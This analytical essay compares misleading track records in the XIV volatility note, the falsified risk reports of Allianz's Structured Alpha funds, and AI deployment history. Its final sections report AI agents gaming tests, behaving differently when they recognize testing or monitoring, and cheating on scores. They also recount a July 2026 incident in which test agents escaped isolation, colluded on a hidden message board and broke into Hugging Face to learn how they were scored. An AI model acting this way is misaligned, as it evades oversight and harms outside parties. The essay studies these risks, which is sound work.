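The note's fall by 4 p.m. implies that futures had risen 33 percent by then, and its final fall implies a total rise of 96 percent, which gives an m of about 0.66. With funds half as large, m would have been 0.33 and the total rise only 49 percent. XIV would have lost about half its value, and the early-termination clause would not have applied. XIV had been about half as large the previous July, at roughly $833 million, according to *Vega volumes triple on Vix spike*. The model is crude, because some of the 33 percent already came from traders buying ahead of the funds, and some of the later rise came from other traders closing losing bets. But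 it explains why seven years of data on a smaller XIV could not have contained this loss.

At least one professional stress test came close to the amount the funds actually had to buy. In Global Volatility Summit's *August 2017 GVS Newsletter* (2017), the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital estimated that if VIX futures rose by about 100 percent, the funds would need to buy about $110 million of "vega", or about 110,000 contracts by its own conversion. BlueMountain expected total trading of more than a million contracts, so it judged the purchases to be only 10 percent of the volume and not a major concern. But the funds had to buy within minutes of the stock market's close, when few others wanted to sell.

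### What the documents disclosed

Credit Suisse's 2014 supplement warned that in almost any scenario the note's value was likely to be close to zero after 20 years. The January 2018 version stated, "The long term expected value of your ETNs is zero." The consulting firm SLCG (2018) also quoted a passage explaining that a one-day rise of more than 80 percent in the futures would almost certainly make the note subject to termination.

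The sentence about expected value is doubtful if taken literally. Murray and Sammon found that XIV's average daily return from November 2011 to its end was 0.234 percent, even with the collapse included. A dollar earning that return every day would have grown to $40.25, but a dollar held in XIV became 94 cents. A single loss of more than 90 percent lowers the average over some 1,580 days by only about 0.06 percentage points, yet it wipes out nearly all of a holder's money. An investment with a high average return can therefore be almost certain to ruin anyone who leaves all their money in it.

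A holder could calculate from the documents how a given rise in futures prices would affect the note, but not how much Credit Suisse's own buying might raise those prices. The documents warned that the bank's hedging could affect the futures index, but added that the bank had no reason to believe the effect would be material. According to the complaint, its purchases had already driven up futures prices in the spikes of 2011, 2015 and 2016, and its risk committee had received reports each time. The appeals court revived part of the lawsuit in 2021, and the investors filed Cohen Milstein's *Consol. Third Amended Complaint* (2026).

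### Replaying the rule through earlier crises

Because the formula was public, an investor could apply it to crises that predated XIV. The 2014 supplement charted the futures index back to December 2005, using calculated values for the years before the index began, so the chart included the autumn of 2008.

The VIX rose from about 21 at the end of August 2008 to about 81 on 20 November. For a note with an exposure of −1, the final value is approximately

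(starting index / final index) × e^(−V)

where V is the sum of the squared daily changes. If the futures tripled over 58 trading days and typically moved 6 percent a day, V would be about 0.21 and the note would keep 27 percent of its value. That is a terrible loss, but a gradual one. The VIX itself never rose by much more than a third in a day that autumn, and futures usually move less than the VIX, so the termination clause would probably not have applied.

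VIX futures did not exist in October 1987, but an older version of the VIX, which Cboe later calculated back to 1986, rose from about 36 to about 150 on the day of the crash, an increase of more than 300 percent. If futures had risen only a third as much, an inverse note would have lost all its value that day.

The calculation needs only one plausible day on which volatility futures double, so the 1987 crash is relevant even though it is a single day and nobody knows how the futures would have behaved. The calculation got the size of the loss right but part of the cause wrong. Share prices fell 20 percent in the 1987 crash, but a 4 percent fall was enough in 2018 because the funds' own buying of futures pushed prices up further. An investor who replayed the old crises would have known that XIV could go to zero, but would probably have thought it would take a much worse day.

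### Why holders stayed

Some holders understood the bet, and for them staying was not necessarily a mistake. A note that gains 39 percent a year unless a crash makes it worthless breaks even when the yearly chance of a crash is 1 − 1/1.39, or 28 percent. Few people would have put the risk that high. At a steady 39 percent, someone who kept $1,000 in the note and withdrew the gains each year would have taken out about $2,700 in seven years before losing nearly all of the $1,000. Someone who invested $1,000 at launch and never sold got back $599. The calculation makes XIV look better than it was, since the 39 percent comes from a period without a year like 2008, but it shows that an informed holder had more reason to limit the size of the bet than to avoid it.

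Other holders apparently did not understand XIV. In BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled*, traders recall that professionals had noticed the crowding, while many retail investors were unaware of the daily rebalancing. Wolf Street's *Retail Investors' Mad Rush into Short Volatility, and How They'll Get Crushed* (2014) warned that a volatility spike like that of 2008 would make XIV's holders very unhappy, and in 2017 *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows* reported critics' concerns about the feedback loop and the termination clause.

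Investors probably discounted these warnings because each earlier spike had been a good time to buy. Money arrived fastest at the end. In January 2018 a record $1.7 billion flowed into the two largest funds of this kind, according to FA Magazine's *VIX at 38 Is Waterloo for the Beloved Short Volatility Trade*. Credit Suisse issued at least 4.2 million new notes between 29 January and 2 February, so more than a quarter of the nearly 15 million notes outstanding on the day of the collapse were about a week old. The buyers of these new notes had seen the earlier gains but had not received them. The $700 million of purchases during the hour of wrong prices fit the same habit of buying after a spike, although those buyers were also relying on a false published value.

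### The successors

XIV's main rival, the fund SVXY, lost 90 percent of its value that day but survived, Brøgger reports in *Afledte VIX-produkter*. Its manager then cut its exposure from −1 to −0.5, so the fund now loses half its value instead of all of it if the futures double in a day. By the rebalancing formula, it must also buy futures worth only 0.75 times its assets for each 100 percent rise, instead of twice its assets. In July 2026 it had $224 million in assets, so a 33 percent rise in the futures would require it to buy about $55 million of them, compared with about $1.1 billion for XIV on the day it collapsed.

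SVXY has done well with its smaller bet. Barchart reported in July 2026 that the fund had gained 107 percent in five years, compared with 71 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. That period includes August 2024, when the VIX briefly passed 60, and April 2025, when stocks fell sharply after new American tariffs. But a five-year total doesn't show the losses along the way, and XIV's total looked even better in January 2018. Investors can also take the original risk again through a newer fund, SVIX, which has offered an exposure of −1 since 2022.

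On 5 November 2026 the VIX jumped 70 percent, from 16.61 to 28.18 (Tiarsmith, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*, 2026). Earlier that day, when the VIX was up 39 percent, funds that hold short-term VIX futures had gained 23 to 27 percent (Sanyal, *As VIX Explodes, Volatility ETFs Ride Wall Street's $2.2 Trillion Meltdown*). If the futures kept rising in the same proportion to the VIX until the close, they gained 40 to 50 percent. A note like XIV would have lost that much, and SVXY about half as much. In 2018 the futures rose almost as much as the VIX in percentage terms, so there is no sign of a similar squeeze in the November figures. The VIX later fell, surged again and closed just above 19 on 1 December (EconoTimes, *VIX Ends Just Above 19 as Traders Buy Major U.S. ETF Calls*, 2026).

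The same arithmetic now applies to funds that double or triple the daily return on shares, a much larger group with more than $100 billion in assets. Murray and Sammon describe a fund that paid twice the daily return on shares in the carmaker Lucid. On 14 July 2026 those shares fell more than 50 percent during the day on bankruptcy rumors, then recovered to close 16 percent down. By then the fund's trading partner had closed its position, and the fund's holders got nothing.

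Hong Kong's regulator responded to the rebalancing problem the same month by requiring some of these funds to vary their leverage from day to day, up to two times. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) found that such a rule leads to far less forced trading, because managers can stay passive in a crisis. However, this flexibility makes the funds harder to test against past crashes such as 1987 or 2008, because an investor would have to guess what the manager would have done instead of applying a fixed formula.

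## Allianz's Structured Alpha funds and their falsified risk reports

XIV's formula was public, but clients of Structured Alpha, a family of 17 options funds, depended on what the managers told them, and the managers lied. Allianz Global Investors U.S. (AGI), a subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz, ran the funds. According to the SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, about 114 institutions invested roughly $11 billion, including pension plans for teachers, clergy and bus drivers. The funds performed well until the pandemic crash of March 2020, when they lost more than $7 billion.

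### How the funds earned their returns

Each fund held ordinary investments that tracked a benchmark, such as the S&P 500 or US Treasury bills. The managers pledged these as collateral for options trades, which they said would add to the return whether shares rose or fell. Structured Alpha 500 aimed to beat its benchmark by 5 percentage points a year, and Structured Alpha 1000 aimed for 10, which required more options per dollar invested.

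Much of the extra return came from selling options, a form of insurance. Metropolitan Transportation Authority's *Complaint* (2020), from a lawsuit by the pension plans of New York's transit workers, includes an example from the managers' presentations. With the index at 100, the fund sold calls with a strike of 106 and puts with a strike of 91, and it kept all the premiums if the index ended between the two. The fund also bought puts with a strike of 94 and sold puts with a strike of 86, which together made money in a moderate fall. If the index ended at 90, the 94 put paid the fund $4 and the 86 put cost it nothing.

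The fund would lose money on all the puts it had sold if the market fell steeply, so the managers promised to buy a larger number of puts as hedges, with strikes 10 to 25 percent below the market. *In re Allianz Global Investors U.S. LLC Alpha Series Litigation* (Failla, 2021), a judge's ruling on lawsuits by a group of clients, records the clients' claim that AGI had told them no fall in shares could force a margin call.

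Hedges cost money every month and pay nothing in calm years. AGI charged no management fee but took 30 percent of each quarter's return above the benchmark, so until a crash came, every dollar it saved on hedges added about 30 cents to its fees. Gregoire Tournant, who ran the funds, and Trevor Taylor, the other lead manager, each earned $13 million in 2019.

### What the managers changed

When AGI pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022, it accepted the account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. According to that account, protection became more expensive in late 2015, and Tournant began having the funds buy cheaper puts with strikes much further below the market. The price of protection rose again in February 2018, the month XIV collapsed. From then on, the average strike was 30 to 50 percent below the market, while AGI still promised 10 to 25 percent in its marketing.

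Capital Decimation Partners could have attracted investors with accurate monthly returns. Structured Alpha's clients asked for much more than that, including lists of positions, stress tests and daily returns, so the managers edited those too:

| Figure | True value | Value sent or shown to clients |
|---|---|---|
| Projected loss in a market crash | 42.15% | 4.15% |
| Projected loss in a one-day fall, another report | 30.95% | 10.95% |
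| Projected loss in a one-day fall, a third report | 30.82% | 15.41% |
| Actual loss on 24 August 2015 | 18.26% | 9.26% |
| Distance of one hedge's strike below the market | 45.01% | 24.71% |

Someone changed 42.15 to 4.15 by deleting the digit 2. The altered strike in the last row falls just inside the promised limit of 25 percent. The S&P 500 fell by 34 percent between 19 February and 23 March 2020. A put bought at the peak with the altered strike would have been worth at least 9 percent of the index's peak level on 23 March. The index never came near the true strike.

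Tournant changed Structured Alpha 1000 Plus's loss on 24 August 2015 from 18.26 percent to 9.26 percent, which hid the best warning in the funds' history. The S&P 500 fell only about 4 percent that day. Tournant also reduced the fund's gains on nearby days. A fund needs a 22 percent gain to recover from an 18.26 percent loss but only a 10 percent gain to recover from a 9.26 percent loss, so reducing both the loss and the gains made the daily returns look less volatile without much effect on the total. A client who checked them against the monthly return might have found nothing wrong.

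The managers altered more than 75 risk reports, which went to six investors and to four consultants who advised about 35 others. For one prospective client, Tournant relabeled 31 of a fund's 576 positions from sold options to bought options, and the client invested. In the indictment of Tournant, the U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that Taylor had emailed him an 18-step guide to altering one kind of spreadsheet efficiently.

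The largest client, with more than $1.3 billion in the funds, had negotiated an agreement that tied its target return to the VIX, so that the managers would take less risk when markets were calm. They often ignored the agreement and showed the client false reports. Prosecutors alleged that in 2018 and 2019 the managers exceeded the agreed target by up to 200 percent, for example by aiming for 15 points if the target was 5.

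AGI also set limits on the size of the funds, because a very large seller of options can find it hard to buy them back without moving prices. The funds outgrew these limits, and the managers did not hide this from the firm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, AGI's product committee received reports showing this but never recommended that the funds shrink or stop accepting more money. The committee had closed certain funds to new investors, but Tournant let new investors in anyway.

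### The losses of March 2020

Structured Alpha 1000 was down 22 percent for the year by the end of February. On 9 March its brokers demanded additional collateral that it could not provide. AGI reported that the fund was down 52 percent on 13 March and almost 87 percent on 17 March, by which time the brokers had taken control. The transit workers' plans had $331 million in the fund at the start of the year and got back $9 million, a loss of 97 percent. The plans had tried to withdraw in early March, but AGI would not let them leave until the end of April.

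The SEC's *Harmed Investor* (2023) notice reports losses above 90 percent in certain funds, but the funds together lost about 64 percent ($7 billion of $11 billion), so others lost less. This fits the funds' design, since those with lower return targets sold fewer options per dollar. About $3.2 billion of the loss was clients' original investment. The rest was past gains, which existed only because the funds had not yet gone through a crash.

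### Was the market to blame?

AGI at first attributed the fund's heavy losses to the market. In a letter of 25 March 2020, it told the transit plans that the losses had come in severe global turmoil despite the investment team's efforts.

This argument has some merit. The S&P 500 lost a third of its value in less than five weeks, and the VIX went from 14 to 75 in about three weeks. The promised hedges were designed for a fall of 10 to 15 percent in less than five days, and a month-long slide would have been harder for them to handle even if the managers had kept their word. Failla quotes a 13 March email in which AGI explained that the puts the funds had bought would expire before the ones they had sold. Replacing the puts they had bought had become very expensive.

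But the possibility of a large loss was no surprise to anyone who had seen the original risk reports, which projected losses of 30 to 42 percent in a single day. The managers also took on more risk after the fall began. The transit plans alleged that between the end of January and the end of February, Structured Alpha 1000 went from 8,400 to 31,636 sold puts, net of those it had bought, with strikes between 2,400 and 2,900. If the average strike was 2,650 and the fund had held them until the index reached 2,237, it would have owed

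31,636 × 100 × (2,650 − 2,237) ≈ $1.3 billion.

The plans owned more than a fifth of the fund, so the fund was worth at most about $1.65 billion at the start of the year and $1.3 billion at the end of February. This one bet could have lost the fund's entire value.

The plans blamed the fee, because after a 22 percent loss a fund has to gain 28 percent before its managers can earn another bonus. At the rate the managers were aiming for, that would have taken nearly two years. Foster and Young found that such a rule does not stop unskilled managers from gambling, and here it may have encouraged managers to gamble after a loss. Carpenters Trusts (2020), a group of benefit plans in Washington State, accused AGI of also doubling down after losses in three other funds.

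The plans also pointed out that funds trading options and volatility gained an average of 1.14 percent in that quarter. This is weak evidence, since some of those funds buy options and should profit in a crash. In the defence's favour, even the honest reports would not have prepared investors for a loss of 97 percent, because they modelled a single day and could not include trades that the managers had yet to make. The clients' lawsuits did not address this.

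### Guilty pleas and sentences

In May 2022 AGI pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Its criminal fine was $2.3 billion, which Shearman's *U.S. Investment Firm Enters $6 Billion Parallel Resolutions With DOJ And SEC* (2022) describes as 40 percent below the bottom of the guideline range, a discount for cooperation and other factors. AGI also forfeited $463 million and agreed to a civil penalty of $675 million. AGI and its parent paid the victims more than $5 billion. AGI lost the right to advise US registered investment funds for ten years. Allianz said that a handful of people who had since left had committed the crimes.

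Taylor and the third manager, Stephen Bond-Nelson, pleaded guilty in March 2022 and cooperated with prosecutors. Tournant held out until June 2024, when he admitted two counts of investment adviser fraud. The SEC's *Gregoire P. Tournant; Trevor L. Taylor; Stephen G. Bond-Nelson* (2025) lists the outcomes:

| Manager | Sentence | Fine | Forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregoire Tournant | 18 months of home confinement and three years of probation | $250,000 | $17.6 million |
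| Trevor Taylor | Three years of probation | $4,000 | $13.5 million |
| Stephen Bond-Nelson | Three months of home confinement and three years of probation | $4,000 | $1.6 million |

Prosecutors had asked for at least seven years in prison for Tournant. His lawyers argued that he was remorseful and that the case was less serious than a typical adviser fraud, according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Allianz employee spared prison time over 7 billion funds collapse* (2024). Structured Retail Products' *Ex-Allianz senior manager spared prison in Structured Alpha saga* attributes the lenient sentence to health problems. Prosecutors put his pay over the period at more than $60 million, so the fine and forfeiture took less than a third of it. A penalty of that size would do little to deter a manager who cared only about money.

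### Why more reports added so little

All the stress tests came through the same few people, who earned more when clients thought the funds were safe. A client who received a reassuring test every month might have felt better informed than they were.

Suppose a client thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fund would lose heavily in a crash. Suppose also that a safe fund always produces a reassuring report, while an honest report on a dangerous fund is reassuring one time in ten, by accident. If nobody falsified reports, two reassuring ones in a row would cut the client's estimate from 20 percent to about 0.25 percent.

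Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the managers of a dangerous fund would falsify every report. The first reassuring report cuts the client's suspicion that the fund is dangerous to 4.5 percent, and the second cuts it to 2.7 percent, but further reports can never bring it below 2.4 percent. If the client puts the chance of falsification at 50 percent, the floor is 11 percent. To go below the floor, the client needs evidence that the managers cannot edit.

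Managers can also mislead clients without forging anything. The SEC (2021) accused LJM, another seller of options, of telling clients that one fund's worst-case daily loss was 20 percent. LJM got this figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9 percent, and rounding up, although it ran stress tests on historical crashes every trading day.

### Who could have checked

The simplest way for clients to check the risk reports was to get them directly from IDS, the separate Allianz company that calculated them every day. The pay of IDS staff did not depend on the funds' returns, and AGI advertised this independence, but clients received the reports from the managers' own group. A client who had insisted on direct delivery would have seen the projected loss of 42 percent. AGI's lawyers compared the IDS reports with the clients' versions in August 2020, after the SEC had begun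 to investigate, and the differences were obvious enough that they asked Bond-Nelson to explain them.

Consultants gave their clients less protection than the clients probably assumed. They were independent of Allianz Global Investors, but some of them relied on the altered reports, so their approval did not add separate evidence about the funds' risk.

Nobody at AGI was responsible for checking that the funds' hedges matched the marketing. An internal audit in 2017 found outdated descriptions of risk in the sales material and called for a thorough review, but AGI gave that review to product specialists in Tournant's group, whose pay depended on the funds' performance. Some of Tournant's staff knew that he and Bond-Nelson were changing numbers. They accepted the explanation that the two were correcting the back office's mistakes, which was easy to believe because the back office did make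 mistakes.

AGI's risk department also ran its own stress test on the funds. Prosecutors alleged that Tournant told Taylor to buy enough cheap puts to pass it. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose the index is at 100 and a fund has sold 100 puts with a strike of 91. It can hedge by buying 150 puts at a strike of 75 for $1 each, or 1,000 puts at a strike of 55 for 5 cents each.

| Fall in the index | Result with 150 puts at 75 (cost $150) | Result with 1,000 puts at 55 (cost $50) |
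|---|---|---|
| 34% | −$1,150 | −$2,500 |
| 50% | −$350 | +$900 |

These results leave out the price of the options. The cheap hedge looks better in a test that uses only a 50 percent fall, but it is useless in a fall like that of 2020. The fund can pass such a test without falsifying anything.

The funds' brokers knew the true positions because they held the collateral and had to calculate how much the funds needed. A statement sent directly from a broker to a client would have listed the strike of every put, which the client could have compared with the promised range without any mathematics. In the requests prosecutors described, clients instead asked the managers' group for the data. The largest client was in the best position to demand more, because some of the funds existed only for that client.

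An outside auditor would probably have been less useful, because auditors normally confirm that a fund's year-end holdings exist and are valued correctly. AGI's own records of the holdings were largely accurate. The managers altered the copies sent to clients, which an auditor of the accounts would have no particular reason to see.

Clients could also have recalculated the stress tests. The transit plans did so for their lawsuit, using Structured Alpha 1000's month-end positions and market prices. At the end of January 2020, before the crash, the worst loss in their range of scenarios was about $232 million on S&P 500 options and around $1 billion on VIX options, together about three-quarters of the fund's value. By the end of February, the two figures were $1.05 billion and $3.1 billion, together more than three times the fund's value by then.

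The plans made this calculation after the collapse and had a reason to stress the danger, but their range of scenarios was not extreme. The January scenarios stopped at a price of about 31 for VIX futures, and the VIX itself reached 75 six weeks later. A client would have needed to get the positions from a broker first, because recalculating from an altered list would only have confirmed the managers' false figures. Even a broker's statement from the end of January would not have included the puts that the fund sold in February.

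## AI systems in use: what an uneventful history shows

Structured Alpha's clients needed evidence its managers could not alter. Everyday use seems to provide such evidence about AI systems. Millions of people use language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write text and code on request, and no such model has yet caused a mass disaster or taken control of anything from a government. But inferring from this clean record that the models are safe is like inferring from a fund's good months that the fund is safe.

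### Who makes the argument

Developers make a more careful version of this argument. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The report assessed the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", partly because earlier models "have been deployed widely enough, including in relatively high-stakes use cases" that the company would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been pursuing such goals. It had seen none, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability.

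A clean record supports this argument only if people used the older models in situations where a dangerous one would have acted, somebody could have noticed, and the new model is enough like the old ones for their history to count. Anthropic acknowledged that "this is not a fully general form of argument" and that it could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. It also accepted that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, but thought this very unlikely without some intermediate failures first.

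An earlier pilot report from Anthropic (2025) left out most of the evidence from public use of Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis could also cover later models. A company judging a model on its release day has no history of use for that model and has to rely on the history of its predecessors.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with its conclusion. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a trial. If each week is one trial, five clean weeks rule out only a weekly risk above 45 percent. If each conversation is a trial, there are millions of trials, and the rule of three gives a tiny upper bound on the risk per conversation.

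Anthropic relied less on the continuity argument as its models improved. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was a bigger step up in ability than earlier releases, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says of it, "we accord less overall weight to this continuity argument than we have previously". In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

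In its August report, Anthropic still inferred safety partly from what it had not seen. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside summary, describes the reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This reasoning depends on the claim that current models are bad at misbehaving in secret. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one does.

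### Self-driving cars, where counting works

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the number of miles n without a death must satisfy

3/n = 1.09 / 100,000,000, so n ≈ 275 million miles.

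A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

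Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has nearly reached the first of these distances. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The injury figure is strong evidence because injury crashes are common. If human drivers would have had 500 of them over those miles, an 82 percent reduction would leave 90, and chance would typically move that number by no more than about 19 either way. Luck cannot explain a gap that large, but a poor choice of comparison drivers could, and Waymo made the comparison itself.

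The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of passing the test. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair count has to include this one. With one death in the record, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars probably do prevent deaths, because many fatal crashes have the same causes as injury crashes, but that conclusion depends on reasoning about causes as well as on crash counts.

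Counting crashes works for cars because one mile is much like the next, most crashes are separate events, and people notice them. The self-driving industry also expanded slowly. In an essay on AI as a "normal technology", the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. The driving record therefore grew under conditions fairly close to those already tested.

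### Fixing common failures can leave the worst ones

Developers also learn from use by fixing problems as they appear. This makes a system better, but may do little about the rarest and worst failures. Suppose an AI system has three kinds of incidents with unrelated causes:

| Damage per incident | Incidents per year | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | $10 million |
| $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
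| $10 billion | 0.1 | $1 billion |

The developer fixes the causes of the first two. This eliminates about 99 percent of incidents but leaves 90 percent of the average damage. The system now has a 61 percent chance of running for five years without an incident, which would make its record look excellent. The smaller incidents that might have kept people alert are also gone.

This argument is weakest in assuming that small and large failures have unrelated causes. If large failures usually start out like small ones, fixing the small ones also prevents some of the large ones. Big software companies release products full of bugs and fix them as users complain, which works well for most products. A capable model may also handle unfamiliar situations sensibly, much as a person can follow the point of an instruction in a case nobody foresaw.

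Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, gives a different reason to distrust a good record. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarizes his view that training rewards models for high scores, that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If so, a fall in detected cheating could mean that the model has improved or that it has become harder to catch.

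In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November, he told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems have overpowered governments and make the decisions.

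The September figures imply that the risk of a takeover grows from 4 percent in the first year to about 6 percent in each of the next two, and they are almost impossible to test by waiting. Suppose someone gives equal odds to Christiano's 4 percent and a sceptic's 0.1 percent. After a year without a takeover, the probability that Christiano is right falls only from 50 to 49 percent. After three such years, with the sceptic's estimate at 0.3 percent for the whole period, it would still be 46 percent. The record also has an extreme survivorship bias, since after a successful takeover there might be nobody able to update it.

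A record that cannot refute a forecast doesn't support it either. Rietz could explain almost any return on American shares by choosing the size and odds of a depression nobody had seen, and a forecaster of AI takeover has similar freedom. Christiano acknowledged that any number he gives is a subjective opinion. His case has to rest on evidence about how training works and how models behave, which skeptics can examine.

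### Millions of conversations, but few independent trials

A model that has handled a billion conversations has not necessarily passed a billion independent tests. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing something disastrous. If the copies fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, so a clean record is very strong evidence of safety. If they all fail together under one shared condition that has a 1 percent chance of arising, the chance of a clean record is 99 percent, so the record is almost no evidence of safety. Lo's hedge funds had the same problem, since they looked unrelated until a common shock hit them all.

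Copies of a model share the same training and therefore many of the same weaknesses. Cars in a fleet also share software, but one car's mistake does not usually cause the others to make it too. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, can pass information and plans to each other, so one agent's mistake can spread to others.

The record of earlier models is weaker evidence about a new version. If a developer has released ten models without a disaster, and each release counts as one trial, the record is consistent with a risk of up to 26 percent for the eleventh. That is too pessimistic if the models are alike, because each one's history is then evidence about the next. But the records of ten similar models used in similar ways also repeat much of the same evidence. Even a small change can matter a lot. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital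 put faulty new software into live use, which its earlier years of smooth trading had not tested, and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

Conditions also change as models gain abilities and access. A weak model with dangerous goals could have a spotless record because it was unable to do much harm. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing, so the company could not rely on limited access to rule them out. By August it was using a still more capable internal model, which it called Model 2, and said its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios reported. It is hard to judge whether an old record still applies when nobody can measure how much has changed. The market for XIV raised the same difficulty, because most of the note's seven calm years came when that market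 was smaller.

Sometimes people are wrong about the conditions behind a clean record. Anthropic's filters are meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in them that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If none of those contractors wanted a weapon, the record would have looked the same with the filters on or off, so an uneventful year did not test them.

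Even so, everyday use reveals things that tests miss, which is the best argument for taking deployment history seriously. Testers failed to catch some obvious faults in early chatbots. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have. Mythos Preview went through a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic's staff began using it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Without monitoring, the same behavior would have occurred, but less of it would have been recorded.

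### Models that recognize a test

AI models may behave more carefully when they recognize a test, and the system cards that developers publish with new models now discuss signs of this recognition. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 was that such recognition might have weakened the results of the model's alignment tests. Upstox reports that Anthropic said the model became somewhat more compliant when it suspected it was being watched. Anthropic did not think this hid anything important, citing other evidence from inspecting the model and observing it in real use.

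A good test result can lose its value if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 20 percent of the tests it mistakes for real situations, and never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes none, it has an 11 percent chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes are good evidence that a model is not dangerous. If it recognizes nine out of ten on average, that chance rises to 82 percent. Tournant exploited a similar weakness with cheap puts that helped his fund pass one stress test but would have been useless in March 2020.

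Ordinary use puts a model in real situations, but a model that can recognize a test may also recognize that someone is monitoring its work, and it might rarely meet a situation in which misbehaving would achieve anything. A model could also mistake a real situation for a test. In a cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic analyzed, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic judged that its actions were consistent with knowing the situation was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make this plainer, the model still took offensive actions. What a model writes about its beliefs is therefore weak evidence of how it would act.

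### No market price, but models can be rerun

Futures prices reflected the risk of a Mexican peso devaluation before it happened, and currency option prices can be used to limit estimates of how large a crash missing from the record could be. No comparable market exists for an AI catastrophe. Even if someone sold a contract that paid out after an AI takeover, its price would provide little information about the risk, because few people would expect to collect. Forecasts like Christiano's are the nearest substitute, but forecasters don't have to back them with money.

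AI researchers can copy a model and run it again under other conditions, whereas nobody can rerun March 2020 to see how a fund manager would have acted under a different bonus scheme. Anthropic's edited transcript was one such experiment. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI ran another after its agents attacked computer systems during tests, and found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

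That is good for ordinary users, but how much it helps depends on the starting rate. If 10 percent of agents would attack without those protections and 0.1 percent with them, a group of 1,000 protected agents would still contain one attacker on average.

Reruns also cover only the situations researchers think of. Investors who replayed XIV's formula through the 1987 crash would have missed the effect of the note's own trades on prices. A developer who replays one agent at a time could likewise miss what a thousand agents do together.

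### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them an unreleased research prototype. It had turned off the safeguards that its products use so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

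OpenAI later invited outside investigators to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, because they believed the scoring system would check their methods as well as their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

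OpenAI's own report shows that the break-in did not come without warning:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried and failed to get internet access that it was not supposed to have |
| 13 May | Agents began to find and use an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet; around that time an internal team saw signs of this and of the messages |
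| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm; on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
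| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |

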